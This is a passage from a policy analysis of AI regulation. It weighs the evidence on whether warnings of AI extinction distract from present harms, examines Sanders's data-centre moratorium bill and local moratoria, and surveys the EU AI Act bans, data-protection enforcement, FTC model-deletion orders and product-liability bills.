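Participants then rated AI's effects on up to three measures: how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it ("capability"), the chance of it happening within ten years ("likelihood"), and how significant it would be if it did ("impact"). Study 1 used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi added the other two after realising that the capability question might mix likelihood and impact together.

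The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
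|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will fall below 0.05 by chance.

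Six of the seven estimates are positive, which is the opposite of distraction, though only one of them is statistically significant. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the impact rating in Study 2, which just misses statistical significance. Impact is arguably the rating closest to what critics mean, since a distracted person might still agree that biased software is common but think it matters less. Study 3 had a larger sample and found no such fall, but it also had people rate all the immediate harms on the list, while Study 2 had them rate only one. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which would be a small effect even if it were real.

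The article's title is a little stronger than its results. The text reports only a lack of "consistent evidence" of distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

A bigger difficulty is that participants can give every harm the highest rating, whereas a committee chair with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject. The distraction argument starts from the premise that time is limited, and the ratings don't account for that. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people in the first two studies to rank issues, which forces a choice, but their published conclusion is based on the ratings.

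The experiments also measured opinions after people read five headlines, while lawmakers have heard years of speeches, briefings and lobbying. The headlines were about danger, and none of the groups read about a proposed ban, so the results can't show how a campaign for a ban affects support for a privacy law.

### News, money and laws

Existential risk gets a smaller share of news coverage than critics suggest. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an OpenAI model to identify 47,731 negative effects of AI in 16,312 of the articles. Of the six kinds of risk they distinguished, societal risks came up most often, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental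 risks. The researchers could not collect nearly three-quarters of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and missing pages. The study period ends a year before the Statement on Superintelligence, but it includes the first pause letter and the alarm that followed.

Warnings of extinction don't seem to hold the public's interest either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for this. If warnings of extinction have trouble mobilising people, they are unlikely to be drawing many away from other causes.

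*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses the claim that warnings of extinction attract investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, at about the time the warnings spread. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that the warnings caused the increase. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it excited investors and frightened other people. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The paper is right that critics have not shown a causal link, but there could still be one.

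Money for work on present harms grew in the same period. In November 2023, the same year as the first pause letter, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for public-interest work on AI, including workers' rights and the protection of democracy. Without the talk of extinction, they might have given more, or they might have given less, because the alarm made all of AI a more urgent subject.

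The critics' best evidence comes from government. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that same month, and three of its four discussions of risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. Only one dealt with effects on society, such as bias and threats to elections. The British government said that other national and international bodies were better placed to handle those harms. That may well be true, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the government was distracted from them.

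Later events fit the argument less well. According to Brookings, policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. If talk of extinction had been holding back action on present harms, this should have been a good time for such action, but in Washington it wasn't. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, which ended its civil rights provisions along with its reporting rules for large models. Republicans in Congress then tried to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years, until the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. One country in one year is a weak test, but it suggests that when politicians lose interest in superintelligence, they don't necessarily turn their attention to surveillance or discrimination, and may simply decide to regulate less.

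Congress has paid some attention to present harms. In August, a law firm's list of federal AI bills included proposals on deepfakes and deceptive election material (Steptoe, 2026). The Senate had passed one of them in January, a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people responsible, but the election bill had only been introduced. Neither Sanders's nor Sobel's ban bill existed in August, so they can't have caused that delay. It is too early to say whether they have slowed other bills since.

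### What Americans tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute commissioned the most widely quoted poll on superintelligence, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), and published the results three days before launching its Statement on Superintelligence. Pollsters gave 2,000 American adults a short description of "superhuman AI" before asking about it.

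In the poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Fortune (2025) reported that 64% wanted to wait for proof of safety, omitting that some of them had said never. Another 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible. From this, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", as Hardin quotes him. That 95% includes the roughly 31% who chose neither answer, some of whom may have had no opinion.

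The poll also found 73% in favour of slow, heavily regulated development. Since 64 and 73 add up to 137, at least 37% of respondents must have given both answers, so people can want both a prohibition and regulation. But the question was about how companies develop AI. It did not mention face recognition or welfare debts, so the 73% doesn't show support for laws on those. A more useful poll would ask people to divide a fixed amount of Congress's time between superintelligence and present harms.

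The institute's own summary cites a March 2025 YouGov survey in which 74% of American adults were concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies, and 37% about AI ending the human race. Similarly, Hoes and Gilardi found that their participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

### Shared opponents, different priorities

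Supporters of a ban can reply that the two causes help each other and the same politicians often pursue both. A month after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill to test advanced AI, they introduced the GUARD Act, which would stop companies from offering AI companions to children. Besides the ban, Sanders has proposed a tax on AI companies' stock and a halt to data centre construction, although the draft bill for the halt, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), begins with warnings of catastrophe.

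Both groups also want limits on the same companies. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which campaigners agreed at a meeting in New Orleans, combines a prohibition on superintelligence with data rights, protection for children and legal liability for developers. Its supporters include ControlAI and Pause AI, but also Public Citizen, Common Cause and the American Federation of Teachers. Signal Foundation president Meredith Whittaker also supports it, although in 2023 she dismissed talk of extinction as a ghost story that was hijacking attention from the problems regulation needed to solve. She may still hold that view, but evidently no longer sees it as a reason not to join campaigners who want a ban.

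A poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with the declaration, found almost equal support for the declaration's parts: 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI, 72% wanted companies to be legally responsible for harm, and 69% wanted a prohibition on superintelligence until someone proves it safe.

Critics can fairly answer that groups with a common opponent may still have different priorities. The declaration has 33 principles (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). None of them mentions electricity, water or pollution, and none deals directly with discrimination in hiring, lending or policing. AlgorithmWatch, the AI Now Institute and Hanna's institute are not on its list of supporting organisations. They may have had other reasons for staying off it, but the coalition left out the harms they work on most or covered them only in general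 terms.

Researchers are divided along similar lines. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) points out that people in both AI safety and AI ethics supported the 2023 pause letter, but describes safety research as treating AI as a problem of control and ethics research as treating it as a problem of justice. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of papers from the two fields. Words about catastrophic risk appeared only in the safety papers, while labour conditions and the environment came up much more in the ethics papers.

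Müller and Spielkamp accept that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other. They think this fails once one side treats extinction as categorically more important, because that side will give up work on present harms whenever the two compete. This seems true of some longtermists, but less obviously true of Sanders, who was interested in the power of large companies long before he was interested in superintelligence.

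Campaigns for a ban could recruit people who are angry about a chatbot or a lost job to support a law that would do little about either. Trippenbach and Scala, two of the researchers who found that people respond better to messages about jobs and mental health than to messages about extinction, work for the Seismic Foundation, which endorses the declaration. Hardin reports that the Future of Life Institute is spending up to $8 million on advertisements to reach Americans "already feeling AI's impact". Campaigning on present harms could also bring money and voters to neglected problems.

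The new Congress may soon provide better evidence. Casar's "skinny bill" against self-improving AI would not cover surveillance or automated decisions, so those would need separate bills. Members of the Progressive Caucus would have to decide how hard to push for those bills while also seeking Republican votes for Casar's.

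## Can a data centre moratorium address both future and present harms?

Six months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders tried to address both future and present harms in one law. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, introduced in March 2026, would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on product safety, privacy, jobs, electricity bills and much else. The bill has made little progress, but hundreds of American towns and counties have adopted their own moratoria, which give some idea of how a national one might work.

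### What the bill would halt

Under the text published by the U.S. Senate, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre, and work already under way would stop. The halt would last until Congress had passed laws to "ensure" eight things. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release, checking that they do not threaten privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity", among other things. Congress would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public. The other five conditions concern data centres built afterwards, which could not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would also have to create union jobs, and the communities affected could reject them.

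A site counts as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests. The first covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second covers any site, whatever its purpose, that has a capacity above 20 megawatts (about the average demand of 16,000 American homes) and can either supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cool its hardware with liquid. Dense power and liquid cooling are typical of AI chips, which run very hot. Connected sites with the same owner count as one, so a company could not avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by splitting a campus into smaller sites.

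A 15-megawatt data centre filled with AI chips would be too small for the second test but would almost certainly meet the first. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so the centre could hold more than 10,000 of them, enough to train a model that the superintelligence bill would pause.

A 30-megawatt cloud centre that hosts websites and company email would usually fall outside the bill, because ordinary servers are air-cooled and draw well under 20 kilowatts a rack. But read literally, the bill would classify the whole site as an AI data centre if it had one dense rack, even if nobody there ran any AI. A university's liquid-cooled supercomputer for climate modelling would also be covered if it were large enough, since the bill has no exemption for research.

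An existing AI centre could keep running but could not swap its chips for faster ones. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", though replacing a broken chip with an identical one is presumably a repair. However, the definition of a data centre includes all the equipment on the site, so the halt might also stop an operator from replacing a dirty generator with a cleaner one or fitting a cooling system that uses less water, even though the bill is concerned with pollution.

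### What would keep running

A moratorium on new data centres would slow progress towards superintelligence, but it would not prohibit anyone from building it. Companies could still use existing data centres for both training and inference, and better training methods would let them get more out of those data centres each year.

Police forces could also keep scanning faces during the moratorium. Even the laws that would end it might not affect this practice, because they need only require approval of AI products before release, and the facial recognition software in police vans is already in use.

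The reporting rules in S. 4214 would help with present harms straight away. The Energy Secretary would have to publish each AI data centre's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies every quarter, and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) points out that estimates of these effects vary greatly because researchers cannot get the companies' own data. Congress could pass the reporting rules without the moratorium.

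### Stopping construction from moving abroad

A company that could not build in Ohio might build in Malaysia instead. S. 4214 would make this harder by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those it calls for Congress to pass. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, says the aim is global coordination on AI safety and mentions only advanced AI chips and computing hardware of American origin, but the bill covers any product containing an integrated circuit if the buyer wants it for an AI data centre, or for training or running AI at scale.

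Hardly any country would qualify to buy American chips, because it would have to share AI wealth with its people, refuse subsidies and let communities reject data centres. American chipmakers would lose most of their foreign buyers, and their American customers would have no new data centres to put chips in. Other governments would have a strong reason to pass such laws as long as they had no other supplier. Companies could still rent space in foreign data centres that already had chips, or build new ones abroad with Chinese chips. Building with Chinese chips would become more attractive the longer the moratorium lasted.

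### Hundreds of local moratoria

Local governments adopted 603 restrictions on data centres in 445 counties between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026, according to *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026). Voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres by the day after the November midterms, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls, according to Ballotpedia figures in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

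Councils mostly give local reasons for pausing data centres. When DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day pause in July 2025, it cited diesel fumes, water demand, stormwater, noise and possible increases in electricity rates (Bommarito, *Moratorium Nation*, 2026). Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for 180 days over similar worries. Boise, Idaho, adopted its moratorium as a precaution in November 2026, when it had no applications for very large centres.

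Most of these pauses are short, partly for legal reasons. Bommarito advises councils to set a fixed end date and finds that courts most often uphold moratoria of six months to a year. Courts also expect a council to use the time to write permanent rules. Virginia and Pennsylvania do not allow local moratoria. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, concluded that it could not impose one and made developers seek special approval for each project instead.

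Councils have used their pauses with mixed success. Independence, Missouri, approved new zoning rules for data centres on 5 October 2026, while its pause was still in force (Palmer, 2026, *Amid moratorium, Independence passes new rules for data center, battery storage zoning*). Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027. Marshalltown, Iowa, set a four-month pause from August, and in November its council was still arguing over draft rules, in a debate that lasted more than three hours.

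In St. Charles, Missouri, a one-year moratorium led to a proposal for a permanent ban. All ten council members sponsored the moratorium in August 2025, after residents objected to the secrecy around a proposed data centre and its possible effect on their water. The developer had already withdrawn the roughly $1 billion project. City staff then drafted an ordinance that would define data centres and leave them off the list of permitted uses (*Missouri Moratoria*, 2026). Before the final vote, scheduled for May 2026, opponents argued for regulating new centres instead, according to Hoodline's *St. Charles showdown residents pack city hall over data center ban* (2026).

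It is less clear how much construction the local moratoria have prevented. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined more than 300 of them project by project. It expected them to delay only three projects, which account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The other moratoria tended not to cover a project's site, permit or timeline. Charlotte, North Carolina, for example, stopped accepting new applications in June 2026 but let developers finish projects it had already approved, according to the city's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

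Miklian is more positive, finding that restrictions were most likely to prevent construction when councils adopted them within six months of a project's announcement. Both findings can be true because a pause can stop a project that still needs permits but not one that already has them. Miklian's comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a restriction from the effects of angry residents or a developer's financial troubles, and in St. Charles the developer gave up before the council voted. S. 4214 would close most of the gaps that SemiAnalysis describes, because it covers the whole country and applies to construction already under way.

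### New York's statewide pause

New York's moratorium is the closest precedent for S. 4214. By May 2026, developers in the state had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the grid, with more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025. On 4 June the legislature passed a one-year halt on certain permits for centres of 20 megawatts or more, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The legislature also attached rules on renewable energy, labour standards and payments to host communities.

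Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill, which her office said needed more work. On 14 July she issued a narrower executive order, citing utility bills and natural resources. The state's environmental department must stop processing certain permits for centres of 50 megawatts or more until another department has studied their effects on energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the order exempts centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The order also does not affect local permits, and it lets the environmental department finish processing any application that was complete before 14 July.

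The order also started work on rules for after the moratorium. Officials had 60 days to write a framework that towns could use to negotiate with developers over local hiring and investment, and to set up a working group on who should pay for grid upgrades. They must also consider making data centres pay some of those costs in advance.

Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, said local governments should be free to make their own deals with technology companies. New York had not attracted the biggest data centres, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), so the state was giving up less than Texas or Virginia would.

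Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but the order has no deadline, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out. Like the moratorium in S. 4214, the pause ends when a condition is met. New York's condition is an environmental study that a single state department can finish, while S. 4214 requires Congress to pass laws on eight contentious subjects.

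### Eight demands and one halt

The long list of demands in S. 4214 is politically useful because it appeals to several groups, none of which would be likely to win a national halt alone. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that Sanders was the first member of Congress to back a December 2025 letter from more than 200 advocacy groups, which called for a national moratorium because of electricity bills and the climate. The bill adds provisions for trade unions, privacy campaigners and people who fear extinction.

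The same list makes the halt hard to end. If each of the eight conditions had an 80% chance of becoming law and the chances were independent, all eight would pass only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The chances are not fully independent, because Congress could combine the conditions in one bill, but that bill would then face the opponents of every part. The word "ensure" raises the standard further, since it is hard to see how any law could guarantee that a large new data centre will not worsen climate change at all.

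Some supporters would not mind. Mitch Jones of Food and Water Watch, the environmental group that organised the letter, said nobody had yet determined "if – not how – the industry can ever operate" without unacceptable harm. A union that wanted construction jobs would mind after a few years.

No halt is permanent, because a later Congress could repeal it without meeting any of the conditions. But a repeal would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators could keep the halt in place. Deadlock in Congress currently suits AI companies that want no new rules. The strongest argument for the design of S. 4214 is that deadlock would stop these companies from building, so they would have to lobby for regulation instead of against it.

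That pressure to reach a deal would fall hardest on chipmakers, builders and newcomers. Owners of existing data centres could charge more for scarce computing power, so they might be in no hurry to end the halt.

One unmet demand can defeat a whole package, as a small example from Maine shows. The state's legislature passed a data centre moratorium in April 2026 that would have lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt one particular project, in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

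### Limiting buildings to limit AI

Data centres are an attractive target for regulators because they are large, expensive and hard to hide. An inspector can tell whether one is being built, but not what it will be used for, and the same chips may be used to design medicines and analyse police video on the same day.

If data centre construction stopped while demand kept growing, the price of computing would rise for everyone. Uses that need a lot of computing would suffer most. These include training the strongest models, which people worried about superintelligence want to limit, but also large scientific models and free chatbots. Face recognition and hiring software need very little computing, so a halt would barely affect them. It would therefore do little to reduce surveillance and discrimination, though it would reduce new demand for electricity and water and spare some neighbourhoods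 noise and fumes.

Exemptions like New York's would help a hospital with its own data centre. They would do less for a hospital that rents computing from a cloud company, as many do, because the cloud company's building has no single main use.

### Jobs, prices and China

Technology companies say that blocking data centres deprives communities of jobs, and the Maine veto suggests that some towns agree. Meta's planned site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, may cost more than $50 billion, according to Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?* (2026). But most data centre jobs end when construction does, and Miklian describes the local gains in jobs and taxes as typically slim. Supporters of S. 4214 are more worried about jobs that AI might eliminate elsewhere. Ocasio-Cortez said AI was responsible for over 54,000 layoffs in 2025, a figure that probably depends on the reasons employers gave. Stopping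 construction would not reverse those layoffs, since the models involved are already running.

Supporters cite a Bloomberg analysis which found that wholesale power prices had risen by 267% in five years in some areas with many data centres. The wholesale price is only part of what a household pays, and large new customers can lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid, if they pay their full share. In March 2026 technology executives pledged at the White House to shield households from these costs, but critics say nobody can enforce the pledges. A binding rule on who pays, like the one New York is considering, would address the problem more directly than a halt and would also cover data centres already in use.

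The industry's remaining argument is that a halt would hand the lead in AI to China, and Brookings reports that members of both parties in Congress share this concern. Quotations that S. 4214 lists in its support also help its critics on this point. The bill cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as open to slowing down, but both said they would want other countries to slow down too. The bill would halt American construction regardless of what other countries do.

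Its export ban would deprive China of American chips for AI data centres, but China makes its own and could keep building. A one-year halt would probably leave the United States ahead, because it starts with much more AI computing power, but a halt lasting until Congress settled all eight questions might not.

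## Can the law forbid harmful uses and business practices instead?

Lawmakers can forbid a harmful use of AI while leaving the technology legal. The European Union has done this since February 2025. Regulators and courts in the EU and the United States can also control the data that companies collect, the models they build from it and the harm their products cause. As written, these rules cover many present harms that a ban on superintelligence would not, but enforcement has been uneven.

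### What the EU AI Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, now forbids ten practices. This table condenses the legal text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Forbidden practice | Main limit on the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques | Applies only if it distorts a decision and is likely to cause significant harm |
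| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Applies only if it distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |
| Making realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person | Legal with the person's explicit consent |
| Making child sexual abuse material | National law may allow it for police investigations and safety testing |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personality | Applies only if the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
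| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face-recognition databases by scraping the internet or CCTV | Applies only to untargeted scraping |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Legal for medical or safety reasons |
| Using people's faces or bodies to infer race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality | Does not cover labelling lawfully acquired data |
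| Live face recognition by police in public places | Legal for three purposes |

The ban on live face recognition covers only its use. For the other nine practices, it is also illegal to sell or supply the system.

Several of the bans are narrower than they look. Police may still use software that forecasts which streets will have burglaries, because the ban on predicting crime covers only predictions about individuals. The Act allows software for hiring and lending but classes it as "high-risk", which means that suppliers must test it for bias, keep records and let people oversee it. Those duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2027 for some systems and 2028 for others, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

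#### The police exceptions

Police may scan faces in public to look for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Each country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. The police must assess the effect on people's rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency, they can start scanning first and request approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete everything they gathered. Nobody may make a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person based on a match alone. Euronews' *KI-Gesetz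 der EU* (2026) reported a dispute in Italy over face recognition that July.

A police force in the EU therefore could not send out a van with a watchlist of suspected shoplifters, because shoplifting is not on the list of crimes. But it could record the same street and search the footage for faces the next day, because Article 5 covers only identification "without a significant delay". Searching recordings counts as high-risk, so the postponed duties will eventually apply to it.

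A company that breaks Article 5 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small companies the limit is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €700,000. Each country decides how far it can fine its own public authorities, so a police force that misused live face recognition might pay nothing.

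#### The new ban on "nudification"

Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had it produce sexualised images of many real women and some children. The EU was already revising the AI Act, and its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the bans on intimate images and child abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

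The drafters had to account for image generators that people mostly use for harmless pictures. They made it illegal to supply any system intended to produce the forbidden material, but a general-purpose system is covered only if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes and its maker has not added adequate safeguards. As safeguards, the preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

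The preamble adds that the ban should not prevent companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. By contrast, the American superintelligence bill would outlaw possessing a system with a listed ability, however well the owner guarded it.

The text of the new bans suggests that they do not cover private individuals who make such images. It restricts use only by a "deployer", which the Act defines to exclude people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. On this reading, a teenager who used AI to undress a classmate in a photo would be a matter for national criminal law. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, instead takes the bans to cover private individuals.

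Alexandersson has a stronger point about open models. Someone who adapts an open image model to undress people in photos and offers it to others becomes a supplier under the Act, but it isn't obvious that publishing the original model makes its developer a supplier too.

#### Enforcement so far

The EU AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, and authorities could enforce them from that August. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that enforcement powers were scattered among many authorities, and that nobody had announced any enforcement action a year after the bans took effect. The European Union concedes in the Omnibus that member states set up their supervision late. Orrick notes that the Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, which may help.

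Alexandersson reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop nudification apps from spreading, but it used a separate law on online platforms. Article 5 may still have had an effect despite the lack of fines, because some companies may have dropped a product or never launched it, and nobody would hear about that.

### Limits on collecting and keeping data

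Data protection law can stop a harmful system earlier by denying it the data it needs. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a lawful reason to hold personal data. It may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose, and must delete the data when that purpose ends. The GDPR gives extra protection to data on faces and fingerprints used to identify people. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU.

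In February 2024 Britain's privacy regulator acted against Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres. The company had been scanning the faces and fingerprints of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites to record when they arrived and left. The regulator found this unnecessary because the company could have used ID cards or key fobs. It ordered Serco to stop and to destroy the data within three months, except anything the law required it to keep.

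The employees did not have to prove that the scanners had made mistakes or cost them money, and it made no difference whether the scanners counted as AI. A necessity test works well when the purpose is as narrow as clocking in. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot, because the developer can say that its purpose is to improve the model and that almost any text helps.

### Ordering a company to delete its models

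A company that deletes unlawfully obtained data keeps the advantage it gained from it, because models trained on the data still work. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has therefore made some companies delete the models too. It usually does this in a settlement, after accusing a company of deceiving or mistreating its customers.

One of them was Everalbum, a California company whose Ever app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, and that it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. It had also used millions of faces from users' photos to develop face-recognition software for business customers. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos it should not have kept and any model it had developed with its users' face data.

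Everalbum paid no fine. It had already closed the app and renamed itself Paravision, and its chief executive said its latest software used none of the photos. If so, the order made the company destroy a model it no longer needed.

Deletion would be a far greater threat to a company with one very expensive model and no replacement. European regulators have a similar power, according to a December 2024 opinion from the board that coordinates them. But a regulator might well hesitate to destroy a model if millions of people use it and only a small part of its training data was unlawful.

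Copyright law did not make Anthropic give up its models either. In 2025 the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated copies of their books. But the judge had already ruled that training a model on books was fair use, so the authors had little basis for demanding more.

### Making companies pay for harm

People injured by a faulty product can usually sue the manufacturer, but American courts have often doubted whether software is a product. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on the app. The chatbot company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, treating the app as a product for the claims about its design. Both companies agreed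 to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would classify every AI system as a product. A claimant could win by showing that the developer designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an explicit promise about it. The developer would also be liable for a defective system that was unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. This liability would be strict, so the developer would have to pay even if it had taken all possible care.

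To prove careless design, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. In a case like Garcia's, the alternative might be a chatbot that dropped its character and offered a helpline number when a child mentioned suicide. A developer could not escape liability by saying that nobody had programmed the harmful behaviour, because the bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors". It also could not use its terms and conditions to make customers give up their right to sue.

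The bill is also very broad. It covers almost any software that helps make decisions, including software that follows fixed rules, so read literally it would cover many spreadsheets. It also includes government bodies among the possible defendants. It would therefore cover a program like Australia's Robodebt, which none of the superintelligence drafts would cover, although a government might still claim immunity.

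Durbin says in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that the prospect of lawsuits will force companies to design for safety. The bill is in committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and will lapse when the current Congress ends. Lawmakers keep proposing similar bills. An Illinois state senator introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) in February, and in October a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

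### Permits and reports for data centres

Ordinary environmental law already applies to data centres, because a gas turbine pollutes the same way whatever it powers. Under the US Clean Air Act, the operator of a large source of pollution generally needs a permit before starting, and the permit limits emissions.

The turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis show how much difference a permit can make. Opponents' estimate of emissions without permits works out at about 34 to 57 tons of nitrogen oxides a year per turbine. The county's permit of July 2025 allows 15 turbines to emit 87 tons in total, or about 6 tons each. The real reduction could be smaller, since this compares opponents' estimate with a legal limit, but it is probably still large. xAI had already been running turbines for about a year by then, so the permit came too late to protect neighbours from those earlier emissions.

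Reporting duties cost less to comply with but achieve less. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 350 H100 chips, to report their energy and water use every year. That threshold is far lower than the 20 megawatts in the American moratorium bill. But the EU publishes only totals, so a town learns very little about a nearby data centre whose owner wants to expand it. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to record energy use, for regulators rather than the public.

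A permit limits the pollution from one site but doesn't account for how many sites a region can support. Councils have used moratoria partly for that reason.

### AI Now's "zero-trust" agenda

The AI Now Institute gives the fullest version of this approach in *Artificial Power* (2025). It wants a "zero-trust" policy, in which governments would stop relying on companies' promises and their own product tests. Lawmakers would ban the most harmful uses outright and limit how companies collect and use data. The rules would apply at every stage, from data collection to use of the finished product, and companies that build a model for others to apply would get no general exemption.

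An earlier framework, *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), sets out companies' duties in more detail. AI Now wrote it with the campaign groups Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. It would ban emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and fully automated hiring and firing. Companies could not normally collect data for one purpose and use it for another. They would have to show that a system was not harmful before releasing it, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

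Under these rules, an employer could use software to sort applications but could not let it make the hiring decision. The framework would also ban face recognition in public places, which goes further than the AI Act's limits on live scanning by police. A company like OpenAI would be responsible for the model it supplied, even if a customer had used it to build the hiring tool.

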